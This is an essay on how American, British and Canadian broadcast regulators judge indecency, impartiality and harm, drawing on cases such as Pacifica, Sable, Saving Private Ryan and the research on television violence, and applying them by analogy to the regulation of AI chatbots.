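# How broadcast and telecom regulators judged decency, balance and harm, and what AI regulators can learn from them

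## Three regulators and the standards they must apply

In broadcast content regulation, a public body with legal powers supervises what radio and television stations may carry. The regulator is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States, the Office of Communications (Ofcom) in the United Kingdom, and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) in Canada. All three also oversee telephone and internet networks. For decades they have had to rule on whether particular speech was indecent, one-sided or harmful, while people in each country persistently disagree about those judgments. Regulators of artificial intelligence are beginning to face a similar task, because a chatbot's output also depends on contested values when it answers or refuses a question about abortion, or advises a distressed teenager.

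A British dance routine shows how hard the problem is. On Saturday 5 September 2020, the commercial channel ITV showed an episode of the talent programme Britain's Got Talent. At 21:40 the dance group Diversity performed a four-minute routine about that year's events, set to a father's bedtime story about the pandemic. Partway through, a white performer dressed as an American police officer knelt over the group's leader, Ashley Banjo, referring to the killing of George Floyd, a Black man who died in police custody in Minneapolis. Other dancers took the knee and faced a line of riot shields. About 24,500 people complained, while others wrote in to praise the routine. Twelve days after the broadcast, the regulator Ofcom published *Britain’s Got Talent* (2020), a decision explaining why it would not investigate.

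Ofcom considered different types of complaint under separate rules. It assessed complaints that the routine was racist towards white people under the rule on offence, which requires context to justify offensive material. Ofcom thought the routine's central message was one of unity and that viewers of a variety show expect some topical acts. Other viewers thought the routine encouraged violence against the police. The relevant rule is one a programme breaks only if it both condones or glamorises violence and is likely to make others copy it. Ofcom saw one dancer kick over a row of shields and called the scene symbolic. Complaints about children fell under a scheduling rule, and complaints about support for Black Lives Matter fell under the rule on political impartiality, which Ofcom held did not apply to the routine.

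The number of complaints, 24,500, was one of Ofcom's grounds for publishing its reasons, but it had no visible effect on the outcome. That seems right if rules should not bend to a campaign. But Ofcom also decided for itself what the "central message" was and what the audience expected, and it cited no survey on either point. Viewers who found the routine divisive learned only that Ofcom disagreed.

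### Offence, harm and balance

Offence is the distress or disapproval people feel at material, whether or not it injures anyone. Harm is injury that the material causes or is likely to cause. Either can occur without the other. A teenager who enjoys a televised stunt and breaks his neck copying it has been harmed without being offended, while a viewer may be appalled by a swear word but suffer no injury. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law who wrote a separate book on each in the 1980s, treated harm as a setback to a person's interests and offence as a disliked state of mind. He thought the law could sometimes restrain serious offence, but that the grounds for doing so were weaker than for harm and that the law should consider how easily people could have avoided the offence.

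Regulators need different evidence for offence and for harm. Offended viewers are the best witnesses to offence, so a large number of complaints is useful evidence of it. A claim of harm is about cause and effect, often in people who never complained, and no number of complaints can establish it. British law nonetheless groups the two together. Ofcom's *How to use the Code* (2024) explains that the regulator had to take into account "the degree of harm and offence" likely to result from a type of material, the probable audience and its expectations, and the chance that someone would come across the material unawares.

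Balance differs from decency and harm because it cannot always be judged from a single passage. A news bulletin can favour one party even if every sentence in it is inoffensive and harmless. Ofcom's rule therefore lets broadcasters achieve impartiality across a series of programmes. It requires only "due" impartiality, so they do not have to give every view equal time.

### The institutions

Congress created the FCC in the Communications Act of 1934. The FCC licenses individual radio and television stations, and its fines for indecency fall on those stations, not on the national networks that supply much of their programming. The Act denied the commission any power of censorship and, in the same section, banned "obscene, indecent, or profane language" from the air. Congress later moved the ban to the criminal code. *Regulation of Broadcast Indecency* (Ruane, 2011), a legal analysis for Congress,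 explains that the FCC still enforces the ban by fining stations or revoking their licences. Indecency in this sense covers only patently offensive depictions of sexual or excretory organs or activities, so it would not have covered the main complaints about Diversity's routine.

The Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, which the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny performed in Spanish, shows what American complaints look like. A Republican congressman called the lyrics pornographic and the broadcast illegal. According to The Independent's *US agency FCC requests transcripts of Bad Bunny’s Super Bowl halftime performance*, the FCC obtained transcripts from the network, and one commissioner, Anna Gomez, read them and found no violation. The FCC did not immediately comment. It later released the roughly 2,000 complaints it had received about the broadcast, the most in years according to The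 A.V. Club. Some were about the advertisements.

The president nominates the FCC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. Twenty-one House Democrats defended this cap as a way to have decisions "tested by more than one point of view", in a letter quoted in Talkers' *House Democrats Fight for Gomez Renomination* (2026). But the cap does not oblige a president to fill the other party's seats, and by late 2026 Gomez was the only Democrat left. Neenan (2026), in *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees*, reported that a Republican senator was holding up a nominee who would have given Republicans a 3–1 majority, because no Democrat was paired with her. Commissioners have also lost some job security. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade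 Commission from dismissal without cause. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the ruling also applies to the heads of most independent agencies. *SCOTUS*, in the trade publication Radio Ink, counts the FCC among them.

Ofcom is much younger. Parliament established it in 2002, merged five older regulators into it, and gave it its main powers in the Communications Act 2003. It licenses commercial television and radio and, under separate arrangements, also regulates the BBC's programmes. Section 319 of the 2003 Act requires it to write and maintain a code of broadcasting standards. Ministers choose the chair. In the most recent round, thirty people applied, and a panel interviewed five and found three appointable. The government put forward Sir Ian Cheshire, a former head of Channel 4. MPs on the Science, Innovation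 and Technology Committee then questioned him and endorsed him in *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair of Ofcom* (2026), but urged him to improve his knowledge of online safety law quickly. MPs cannot veto a candidate through such hearings. When a member of the public asked Ofcom for its papers on the choice, it said it had none because it plays no part in selecting the candidate.

Canada's Parliament set up the CRTC in 1968 to regulate broadcasting and added telecommunications in 1976. The federal cabinet appoints its members. Under the Broadcasting Act of 1991, it licenses radio and television stations and the cable and satellite companies that distribute them. Of the three regulators, it is the least involved in individual programmes. In *How to make a broadcasting complaint*, the commission describes itself as "not a board of censors" and tells people to complain to the broadcaster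 first. Unresolved complaints about most private stations go to the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council, an industry body that the CRTC formally endorsed in 1991, according to broadcasting-history.ca's *Canadian Broadcast Standards Council*. Complaints about the public broadcaster's news go to that broadcaster's own ombudsman. The CRTC lets the public read its closed complaint files and consults them when a station applies to renew its licence, so a complaint that produced no ruling can still affect a renewal years later.

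The three do not apply the same standards, and the gaps are as telling as the overlaps.

| | Decency or offence | Balance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Ban on indecency from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. and on obscenity at all hours | No general duty since 1987; equal opportunities for election candidates remain | No general standard; the protection of children is a reason for the indecency rule |
| Ofcom | "Generally accepted standards", judged in context | Due impartiality on political and industrial controversy and current public policy | Rules on children, dangerous imitation and other harmful material |
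| CRTC | Regulations against obscene or profane material, plus industry codes | Statutory aim of a reasonable opportunity to hear differing views | Regulations against comment likely to expose groups to hatred or contempt |

### Why a station is not a newspaper

None of these countries has a regulator that judges the decency or balance of newspapers as these bodies judge broadcasts. Each country guarantees free expression, but the guarantees differ in how much restriction they allow. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press and lists no exceptions, so judges have had to define them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Ofcom, allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, and expressly permits states to license broadcasters. Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms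 protects expression in the press and other media, subject to reasonable limits that the government can justify. Under all three, a government must give a reason for treating a broadcaster differently from a newspaper.

The oldest reason for regulating broadcasters is scarcity. Two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so a government must choose who can transmit, and licensing one station keeps everyone else off that frequency. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* in 1969, when it upheld a right of reply for people attacked on air. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a similar right against newspapers.

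Scarcity is a decent argument for balance, because when only a few can speak, it matters that they don't all say the same thing, but it is a poor argument for decency rules, since the number of frequencies doesn't change how coarse a swear word is. The FCC came to a similar view. It relied partly on scarcity when it acted against a radio station over the comedian George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue, the case that became *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Ruane recounts that in 1987 it stopped treating scarcity as a sufficient basis for regulating indecency. Cable television does not depend on the airwaves in this way, and American courts give it stronger protection.

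The remaining arguments concerned the home and children. Radio and television come into the home, and a listener who tunes in halfway through has missed any warning. The FCC borrowed from nuisance law, which mostly aims to move an offensive activity somewhere less bothersome rather than abolish it. For broadcasters, that meant moving offensive material to later in the evening. Cable subscribers, by contrast, have chosen to bring the service into their homes. The obvious objection to the argument about the home is that listeners can turn the radio off.

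Judges have also been wary of treating the privacy of the home as enough reason to restrict broadcasts. When the FCC defended a ban on indecency before midnight in the 1990s, it said the ban would help parents supervise their children, protect children whether or not anyone supervised them, and keep indecent material out of the homes of people who did not want it. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the two aims about children as compelling and rejected the one about unwilling adults. In effect, it ruled that offence alone, without a suspected harm, did not justify state action. The panel still threw out the ban as too broad. The full court reheard the case and in 1995 struck down the extra restriction on commercial stations between 10 p.m. and midnight.

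So the presence of children matters most, and regulators usually protect them by restricting when material can air. American stations may air indecent material from 10 p.m., and British stations must keep unsuitable material away from children before the 9 p.m. "watershed". Children may still be watching after these hours. The FCC noted in 1987 that ratings showed children in the audience well after 10 p.m. In the Diversity case, Ofcom accepted that children may have been watching a family show at 9:40 p.m., but judged the routine suitable for them.

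### Carriers of other people's speech

A broadcaster is responsible for the programmes it chooses, while a common carrier, such as a telephone company, transmits whatever its customers send, on the same terms for all, and is mostly barred by law from interfering. Section 36 of the *Telecommunications Act* (1993), in Justice Canada's current text, forbids a Canadian carrier to "control the content or influence the meaning or purpose" of what it carries for the public unless the CRTC approves. A carrier that wants to block something must therefore persuade the CRTC first, even if it believes its customers would benefit. Which Act applies depends on the activity, not the company, so a cable firm can be subject to the *Broadcasting Act* for its television channels and the *Telecommunications Act* for its internet lines.

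In the 1980s, companies in the United States began selling recorded sexual messages by phone, a business known as dial-a-porn. This tested how much of the reasoning about broadcasting also applied to the telephone. The U.S. Supreme Court described the business in *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989). One New York service took six to seven million calls a month. In Los Angeles, the carrier Pacific Bell collected the special fee from callers and split it with the message provider.

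In 1983 Congress first made it a crime to send sexually explicit phone messages to anyone under eighteen, and told the FCC to work out how providers could screen children out. The FCC began by restricting hours, as it had for broadcasters, and offered a defence to services that ran only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. or took payment by credit card. A federal appeals court set the hours rule aside in 1984 because it shut adults out all day and did not stop teenagers from calling at night. The FCC then turned to access codes, which providers would mail to applicants after checking their age. The court sent that rule back too, because the agency had not properly considered equipment that would block the calls at the customer's end. A third version added scrambled messages, with decoders sold only to adults, and in 1988, about five years after Congress acted, the court found the scheme feasible and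 effective.

In April 1988 Congress replaced the FCC's rules with a ban on indecent commercial phone messages for everyone, including adults. Sable, a Los Angeles provider, sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously held the ban on indecent messages unconstitutional. The justices reasoned that *Pacifica* did not help the government because it rested on a medium that intrudes without warning and that children can easily reach, whereas a caller has to take active steps to hear a recording. The government also had not shown that children would get round the FCC's rules. Congress had made no findings that would rule out a less restrictive method, and the Court would not automatically defer to its judgment where free speech was at stake. Adults therefore had a right to hear over the phone the same words that could get a radio station fined at two in the afternoon. A person typing a question to a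 chatbot seems much more like Sable's caller than *Pacifica*'s listener, so the grounds for regulating broadcasting fit AI poorly, except for the one about children.

Sable lost on obscenity, the narrower class of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. American law judges obscenity partly by local community standards, and the company argued that a national phone service would have to tailor every message to the least tolerant town in the country. A majority answered that Sable was free to tailor its messages to the communities it chose to serve, and that it was responsible for finding out what each one considered obscene.

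## Writing and applying a test for offensive material

In the United States, broadcast indecency, unlike obscenity, is judged by a single national standard, so stations don't have to comply with differing local standards as Sable did. But Congress did not spell out that standard beyond the word "indecent", and Britain's Parliament supplied only the phrase "generally accepted standards". Staff at the FCC and Ofcom have to decide from those words whether a particular recording breaks the rules.

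### A list or a standard

The simplest method is a list of the words, acts or hours the regulator forbids, which staff check the recording against. Two people checking the same recording will nearly always agree, and a producer can check a script before the programme goes out. The alternative is a general standard, which staff apply to each broadcast by considering its time, channel, audience, purpose and any warnings. This lets them take into account why someone used a word and who was likely to hear it, but it takes longer, and the producer has to predict what staff will decide.

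The United States has tried both a list of words and a general definition. Lili Levi, in *The Hard Case of Broadcast Indecency*, a law review article from the early 1990s, writes that for nearly a decade the FCC acted only against repeated use of the seven words in George Carlin's monologue. Jeremy Lipschultz, in *Broadcast Indecency* (1997), found that the FCC took no action against any station for indecency between the *Pacifica* decision and 1987. That year it dropped the list and returned to a general definition. In the next five years, by Levi's account, it fined more than twice as many stations as in the previous seventy-odd years of broadcasting.

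Two later rulings show what was wrong with the list. The FCC fined a San Diego radio station for playing a song that used none of the seven words but described a sexual encounter entirely through the names of chocolate bars and sweets. It did not penalize National Public Radio for broadcasting a police wiretap in which the gangster John Gotti used one expletive ten times in seven sentences, because the recording was evidence in his trial and part of a real news story. A test based on the list alone would have cleared the song and put the news report at risk. A filter that stops a chatbot from using certain words has the same weakness.

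### The American test

Both rulings appear in the FCC's *Industry Guidance On the Commission's Case Law Interpreting 18 U.S.C. § 1464* (2001), a policy statement that sets out a two-step test. Staff first ask whether the material describes or depicts sexual or excretory organs or activities. If it doesn't, the complaint fails, however upsetting the broadcast was. If it does, they then ask whether the material is "patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium".

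The community whose standards apply is the average viewer or listener anywhere in the country, so the sensitivity of the complainant or the mood of one town should not count. The FCC has never explained very convincingly how it knows what this average person thinks. *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* (2006) quotes the commission as saying that it relied on its "collective experience and knowledge", gained from dealing with lawmakers, courts, broadcasters, interest groups and ordinary citizens.

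To decide whether something is patently offensive, staff weigh three main factors, which the 2001 guidance illustrates with actual broadcasts:

- **Explicitness.** Graphic descriptions are more likely to be indecent, but innuendo offers no protection if the sexual meaning is unmistakable, as it was in the song about sweets.
- **Dwelling or repetition.** A Californian newsreader who swore once after fluffing a line got no penalty. Another station paid a fine for a one-line joke about sex with an eight-year-old, because brevity could not outweigh the subject.
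- **Pandering, titillation or shock value.** A Seattle television station showed a school sex education class with realistic models of sex organs, and the FCC found the presentation clinical. Two St. Louis radio hosts read out a woman's account of an alleged rape from *Playboy* and added sheep noises. Their station argued that the story was in the news, and still had to pay.

The guidance gives no weights for these factors and says that usually no single one decides a case, so two officials could agree about all three and still disagree about the result. Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile. Staff cleared an Indianapolis station that had broadcast a mock advertisement for a monster truck called "Big Peter", full of thrusting and exclamations. After the station explained the local humour behind it, they thought the context did not make a sexual meaning inescapable. It's not obvious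 why a listener would find this advertisement less sexual than the chocolate example.

Even so, the most useful part of the document is probably its side-by-side comparison of similar broadcasts with different outcomes, which a regulator of chatbots could copy. A producer learns more from comparing the sex education class with the *Playboy* reading than from the word "pandering". The FCC took seven years to deliver this guidance after promising it in 1994. Robert Corn-Revere, a lawyer quoted in Next TV's *Indecent proposals*, complained that it was little help with close cases, since the FCC had dismissed complaints about more borderline broadcasts than the ones it chose as examples. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani*, Tristani also objected to the guidance, but she called it a "myth" that the standards were too vague to follow and thought the real problem was lax enforcement.

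The test applies only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and the remaining hours are known as the safe harbour. This time limit is the one part of the American scheme that works like a list. In 1988 Congress ordered the FCC to enforce the ban around the clock, but a court struck that down. Congress then set the start of the safe harbour at midnight, with an exception that let certain non-commercial stations begin at 10 p.m. In 1995 an appeals court found no good reason to favour those stations and extended the 10 p.m. start to all broadcasters.

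### The British test

Section 319(4) of the Communications Act 2003 gave Ofcom six matters to consider when it wrote its code. The first four are the likely harm or offence, the size and make-up of the audience, what that audience expects or can learn about the content in advance, and the chance that people will come across the material unexpectedly. The other two, as Ofcom restates them, are the value of telling viewers when a service changes in character and of leaving editorial control with broadcasters. Broadcasters must take the same matters into account when they interpret the code.

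Ofcom's *Section two* (2021) contains the rules on offence. Rule 2.1 requires broadcasters to apply generally accepted standards so that the public is adequately protected from harmful or offensive material. Under Rule 2.3, context must justify anything that may cause offence, and broadcasters should give information, such as a warning, where it would help people avoid or reduce the offence. Staff therefore first ask whether the material could offend, then whether the context justified it, as they did with Diversity's dance routine.

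Ofcom's list of what counts as context is open-ended. It repeats the first four statutory matters and adds the editorial content of the programme, the channel, the time of broadcast, and the programmes shown before and after. No item outranks another, so the British test is no more mechanical than the American one. The British test also covers far more, because Rule 2.3 mentions violence, humiliation, distress, discriminatory language and the treatment of participants who seem at risk of serious harm. The FCC's definition covers none of these unless sex or excretion is involved.

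Ofcom deliberately left "generally accepted standards" undefined. The phrase replaced the old law's ban on offences against "good taste and decency". When Ofcom consulted on the first version of its code, 194 respondents supported the new phrase and 71 opposed it. Some critics feared that the change would lower standards, and others could not see how anyone would apply it. The Evangelical Alliance asked how Ofcom would be objective and consistent when one group's offence might be another's standard. A website called The Melon Farmers proposed avoiding the problem by keeping rules for harm and dealing with offence through warnings alone. Ofcom replied that the meaning of the phrase would change over time, that continuing audience research would inform its understanding, and that its published decisions would give reasons.

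Parts of the British system are nonetheless fixed. Section One of the code, on protecting under-eighteens, sets the watershed at 9 p.m., and the restrictions resume at 5.30 a.m. It bans the most offensive language before the watershed, whatever the context, and allows milder swearing only if the context justifies it. The move to adult material at nine must not be too abrupt, so a broadcaster can't save all of it for 9.01.

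The British open standard thus contains a short list that applies at the hours when children are most likely to be watching. An American station is free of the indecency test from 10 p.m. until morning, but a British channel remains subject to Rule 2.3 all night.

### One documentary under both tests

On 11 March 2004 KCSM, a public television station run by a community college in San Mateo, California, showed *The Blues: Godfathers and Sons*. The film, part of a series produced by Martin Scorsese, brought veteran Chicago blues players together with hip-hop artists. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, it ran from 8:42 to 9:32 p.m. and contained many uses of "the f-word, the s-word" and their variants. A parent complained to the FCC and, according to Inside Higher Ed, mentioned that their child had been awake.

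The FCC first checks when the material aired. The whole film aired before 10 p.m., so the safe harbour did not protect any of it. The FCC then considers the material's subject. The singer Bono had used the f-word as an adverb while accepting a Golden Globe award on live television. In 2003 FCC staff dismissed a complaint about it, partly because he had sworn for emphasis without describing anything sexual. The commissioners overruled the staff in March 2004 and treated the word as sexual however the speaker meant it, which set off years of litigation. Under that reading, the film met the first part of the definition.

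The remaining question was whether the broadcast was patently offensive. The words were explicit and the musicians repeated them, so two of the three factors counted against the station. The third factor, pandering, was harder to judge because people talking about their own lives and music are not obviously pandering to anyone. The station argued that this was how the musicians really talked. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2006), the FCC rejected that argument because the swearing was not "essential to the nature of an artistic or educational work" or to informing viewers about a matter of public importance. It thought that bleeps or substitute words would not have materially altered the film. In March 2006, two years after the broadcast, the FCC proposed a fine of $15,000.

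Ofcom's code did not yet exist in 2004, but it is easy to apply to the same fifty minutes. The first eighteen minutes aired before the nine o'clock watershed. If any of the strongest words came then, the channel would have broken the rule on the most offensive language, regardless of the film's merit or the musicians' authenticity. The remaining thirty-two minutes would come under Rule 2.3. Staff would take into account that this was a serious documentary on a public channel, what viewers of a blues programme expect to hear, and whether the channel had given a warning. They would probably clear that part, but might still criticise the channel for letting strong language continue across the watershed.

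Both regulators could therefore have found against the station, but for different reasons. Under the British rules, KCSM's mistake was to show the film too early, which a scheduler could probably have fixed by starting it at nine. The FCC's objection applied to the whole film and depended on an artistic judgement about whether a documentary about blues musicians needs to let them swear. It is also much harder to show that a word is "essential" than that it is "justified", because a director can explain why a word belongs in a scene, but a film could survive the loss of almost any single word.

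### Soldiers and blues musicians

A year before it proposed the fine, the FCC had reached the opposite conclusion about the same words in a war film. On Veterans Day 2004, ABC showed Steven Spielberg's *Saving Private Ryan* uncut. The FCC's *Commission Denies Indecency Complaints Against Veterans Day Broadcast of "Saving Private Ryan"* (2005) acknowledged that the soldiers' dialogue contained many expletives but concluded that in context they were neither indecent nor profane. It dismissed complaints about the violence because the indecency rules do not cover it. In its full order, which Adelstein quoted, the commission said that cutting or bleeping the words would have "diminished the power, realism and immediacy of the film experience for viewers".

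That reasoning seems to fit the documentary at least as well, since the musicians were real people speaking as they normally did, while the soldiers were actors whose lines the screenwriter could have changed. Adelstein, who had voted to clear the war film, dissented over the documentary on roughly these grounds. He said that coarse language was part of its subjects' culture, and that banning such language would stop the director from conveying what they were like. According to Next TV's *FCC 'Whitewashing' Blues, Says Scorsese*, Scorsese told the FCC that blues musicians' expletives had "shocked and challenged" a society dominated by white people.

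The FCC asked in both cases whether the work needed the words. It answered yes for soldiers and no for musicians, with no evidence beyond the commissioners' own sense of the two films. The war film's audience had ample notice, which could support different results for two programmes with the same vocabulary. The film was famous, and Adelstein recalled in an interview with WNYC Studios' *Context is Everything* that the broadcast carried several warnings and that Senator John McCain had appeared beforehand to caution parents. But the commission did not rely on warnings when it rejected the station's defence.

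The FCC's other rulings that day had problems too. The documentary ruling was part of a batch that covered 51 programme episodes or advertisements, by the count in Radio World's *A Closer Look at the New Assault on Indecency and Profanity*. The FCC cleared more than half of them, including episodes of *The Simpsons* and *The Oprah Winfrey Show*, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2006). It also ruled that "bullshitter", spoken on a CBS morning show, was profane. It later reversed that decision, according to TV Technology's *Critics Blast 2nd Circuit Indecency Ruling*.

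### What the FCC let pass

Published penalties show only what the FCC punished. To study what it let pass, Lipschultz in 1990 obtained 24 tapes that had prompted complaints but no FCC action, and divided them into 171 segments averaging 89 seconds. The segments came from ten radio stations, three of which supplied about two-thirds of them. He and a graduate student coded each segment for its subjects, speakers and use of humour.

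Sexual references appeared in 61.4 per cent of the segments, and one song contained thirty-three. Most of the broadcasts aired in the morning or afternoon, when the indecency rules applied in full. Eleven segments seemed to discuss oral sex, a subject that had contributed to a $6,000 fine for a Chicago station. Lipschultz concluded that the material was hard to distinguish from the broadcasts the FCC had punished, and that the agency's review of speech could be "dangerously arbitrary".

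His figures don't fully support that conclusion, because he did not code a sample of punished broadcasts in the same way. The FCC has always said that a sexual subject is not enough to make a programme indecent, so if staff were attending to tone and purpose, one would still expect a high rate of sexual references among cleared tapes. To show that staff were inconsistent, he would have needed coders to rate cleared and punished segments without knowing which was which, and then to test whether explicitness, repetition and pandering predicted the outcome. A regulator could run that check on its own files quite cheaply.

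The study is better evidence about lists of banned words. Carlin's seven words appeared in only seven of the 171 segments, about 4 per cent. Under its pre-1987 rule, the FCC could have acted on at most those seven segments, and only where a speaker had repeated the word. Listeners had complained about the tapes, so they were mostly objecting to something other than those words.

Some of it may have been the treatment of women. The coders found stereotyped views of men and women in 56 segments, or nearly a third. Lipschultz advised station managers that material degrading to women would usually go unpunished and was a matter for their own ethics. Closer attention to context would not have changed this, because the FCC's definition covers sex and excretion but not contempt. Ofcom's Rule 2.3 lists discriminatory treatment on grounds of sex, so British staff would at least have had to consider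 it. The choice of subjects a test covers can matter more than how carefully staff apply the rest of it.

### Can a broadcaster predict the ruling?

Critics of judging in context usually complain that nobody knows the answer until the regulator gives it. Levi called the FCC's use of its factors "analytically unpredictable" and rather ad hoc more than a decade before the blues ruling, and in 2010 a federal appeals court agreed. Extracts from the court's opinion on LINGUIST List describe two rulings. The FCC had held "bullshit" indecent because it was "vulgar, graphic and explicit", and "dickhead" not indecent because it was not vulgar, explicit or graphic enough. The court found that the commission had repeated its factors without showing how it applied them. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2012, but on narrower grounds that do little to justify the FCC's reasoning about "dickhead".

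Unpredictable rulings also affect programmes that no regulator ever punishes. Sixty-six ABC affiliates, reaching 36 per cent of American television households, declined to show *Saving Private Ryan* on Veterans Day, according to TVWeek's *FCC Rejects 'Saving Private Ryan' Complaints* (2005). They feared penalties, but the FCC unanimously cleared the film three and a half months later. The stations could not get an assurance in advance. Michael Powell, then the FCC's chairman, explained in an article quoted by RBR, a radio trade publication, that reviewing scripts before broadcast "borders dangerously on censorship", which the law forbids. He also defended judging material in context, arguing that the government could not write a rulebook "listing all the bad stuff" because the same material could be part of a serious drama in one programme and mere pandering in another.

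Powell had a point about rulebooks, as the chocolate-bar song and the Gotti tape show. The history of the war film also suggests that the Bono ruling frightened the stations more than the use of context did. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Some stations pass on "Private Ryan" over indecency concerns* (2004) noted that most of them had shown the uncut film on Veterans Day in 2001 and 2002, when the FCC was already using its three factors. By 2004, the Bono ruling had made a single use of one word enough to put a station at risk. The FCC had moved back towards a list but kept the power to make exceptions for works it thought important. A station could no longer assume that a brief expletive was safe, and it couldn't know whether the FCC would make an exception for the film.

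Britain's flat ban on the strongest language before 9 p.m. would also have kept the uncut film off the air in the early evening. But a British scheduler would have known that in advance and could have shown the film later that night. A fixed rule about hours does less damage than a fixed rule about words, because it delays a programme without banning it and doesn't require the regulator to judge the programme's quality. The case for judging in context is strongest after the fixed hour, when fewer children are watching and a mistaken ban would mostly affect adults.

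The law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman gave American stations a crude test in its *Special Advisory to Broadcasters* (2006). It told them to avoid Carlin's seven words and their variations, although the FCC had abandoned that list nineteen years earlier. The firm acknowledged that the FCC had allowed such words in some historical and social settings, but thought recent rulings made it unclear whether stations could still rely on that.

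## Showing that material does harm

Flashing lights can set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so broadcasters in Britain must keep the risk to these viewers low. Ofcom lets them show hazardous flashing only if they can't reasonably avoid it, can justify it editorially and warn viewers first. Hardly anyone objects to this rule, because the harm has been documented and doctors understand its cause. In December 1997, hundreds of Japanese children went to hospital after a *Pokémon* episode with rapid red and blue flashes.

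A regulator that calls material harmful has to establish the type of injury, how the material causes it, roughly how likely it is, and who is at risk. Doctors know all four for flashing lights, but for most contested material at least one is missing.

### Television violence

In March 2004, 39 members of the US House of Representatives asked the FCC what violent television did to children, whether the government could lawfully restrict it, and whether anyone could define it. The FCC replied three years later with *Violent Television Programming And Its Impact On Children* (2007), which reviewed other people's research. The commission ran no study of its own and received very little new evidence.

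Researchers tested whether watching violence made children more aggressive or antisocial, numbed them to violence, or made them afraid of becoming victims. They used three kinds of study, each with a different weakness. In experiments, researchers decide which children see a violent film, so they can be fairly confident that the film caused any difference afterwards, but they usually measure only mild effects within minutes of the viewing. Surveys that compare children's viewing with their conduct can cover serious aggression, but aggressive children may simply prefer violent programmes. Long-term studies follow the same children for years, which reduces that problem but does not remove it. In one that the FCC relied on, researchers recorded what children watched between the ages of six and ten and measured their aggression about fifteen years later. They found that early viewing predicted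 adult aggression even after allowing for the children's initial aggressiveness and intelligence, their parents' education, and how their parents treated them. They still acknowledged that such data are not a strong test of causation.

Experts did not agree on how much research there was. The American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 3,500 studies, all but 18 of which supposedly found a link with violent behaviour. Edward Donnerstein, a researcher in the field, put the number of studies directly about media violence at 200 to 250. Craig Anderson, a psychologist who thought the evidence of harm "unequivocal", explained that some people counted every publication on the subject and others counted only original experiments and surveys.

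Industry groups relied on Jonathan Freedman, a Toronto psychologist who had sorted the studies by whether they supported a causal effect. He gave most weight to field experiments, in which children watch at home or in class and researchers observe them in the playground, and concluded that these did not support a causal effect. A coalition of health and child advocacy groups replied that Freedman had done no empirical research on the subject and had taken money from the film industry. The sociologist Michael Males objected to how laboratory studies measured aggression, which included counting blasts of noise, blows to an inflatable doll and popped balloons. That seems to me the most damaging objection, because hitting a doll made to be hit doesn't hurt anyone.

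The FCC sided with the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, who had found strong evidence that media violence can make children more aggressive in the short term. But it also quoted his admission that nobody could yet say how much exposure, of what types, at what ages or for which children would predict violent behaviour. The commission could therefore point to a harm and a plausible cause, at least over a few minutes or hours, but could not say how likely the harm was or which children were at risk. It still told Congress that action was needed, and suggested restricting the hours when violent programmes could air. *FCC Violence Report Concludes that Parenting Doesn’t Work* (2007), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, complained that the ambiguity of the findings undercut the argument for regulation.

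### Why the FCC could not define violence

The FCC acknowledged that a concise, legally sustainable definition of violence would be difficult to draft, and only suggested an approach to Congress. Violence appears in cartoons, boxing, news and nature programmes, so a definition based on physical force alone would cover a lion hunting a zebra. A narrower definition has to depend on context, and the research the FCC reviewed suggests that the relevant context isn't what most people would expect.

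Barbara Wilson and her colleagues identified eight features thought to affect the risk from a violent scene, including whether the attacker is attractive, whether the violence seems justified, whether it is punished, what happens to the victim and whether it is funny. Wilson found that children's programmes contained more violence than other programmes and more often sanitised and trivialised it. She thought this made children more likely to learn aggression from them. If she is right, a cartoon in which a flattened cat springs back to life may be riskier for a small child than some of the harrowing scenes in *Saving Private Ryan*. A definition modelled on the indecency test, which emphasises what is graphic and patently offensive, would have covered the war film but not the cartoon.

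Adelstein called America "hooked on violence", but according to the Broadcast Law Blog, he and his fellow commissioner Robert McDowell questioned whether the government could draw practical and constitutional lines between permitted and prohibited violence. Congress never enacted the restriction on hours.

### The same research before the Supreme Court

California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, applied the strictest constitutional test, which lets a state restrict speech only for a compelling reason and only as far as necessary.

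California relied mainly on Anderson, the same psychologist who had advised the FCC that the evidence was unequivocal. Scalia replied that nearly all the research showed correlation, not cause, and at best linked violent games to tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Anderson had also conceded that the effects were about as large as those of violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects after children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or looked at a picture of a gun. California had no plans to restrict the cartoons, and this selectiveness made Scalia doubt whether the state was trying to prevent aggression or simply disliked the games. He also held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence was not enough to uphold the law.

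Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the law was invalid, but mainly because its definition of a violent game was too vague to give sellers fair notice. The FCC had lost on similar grounds. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He listed scores of studies in an appendix and argued that judges should defer to the legislature because they lacked the expertise to settle a dispute among psychologists.

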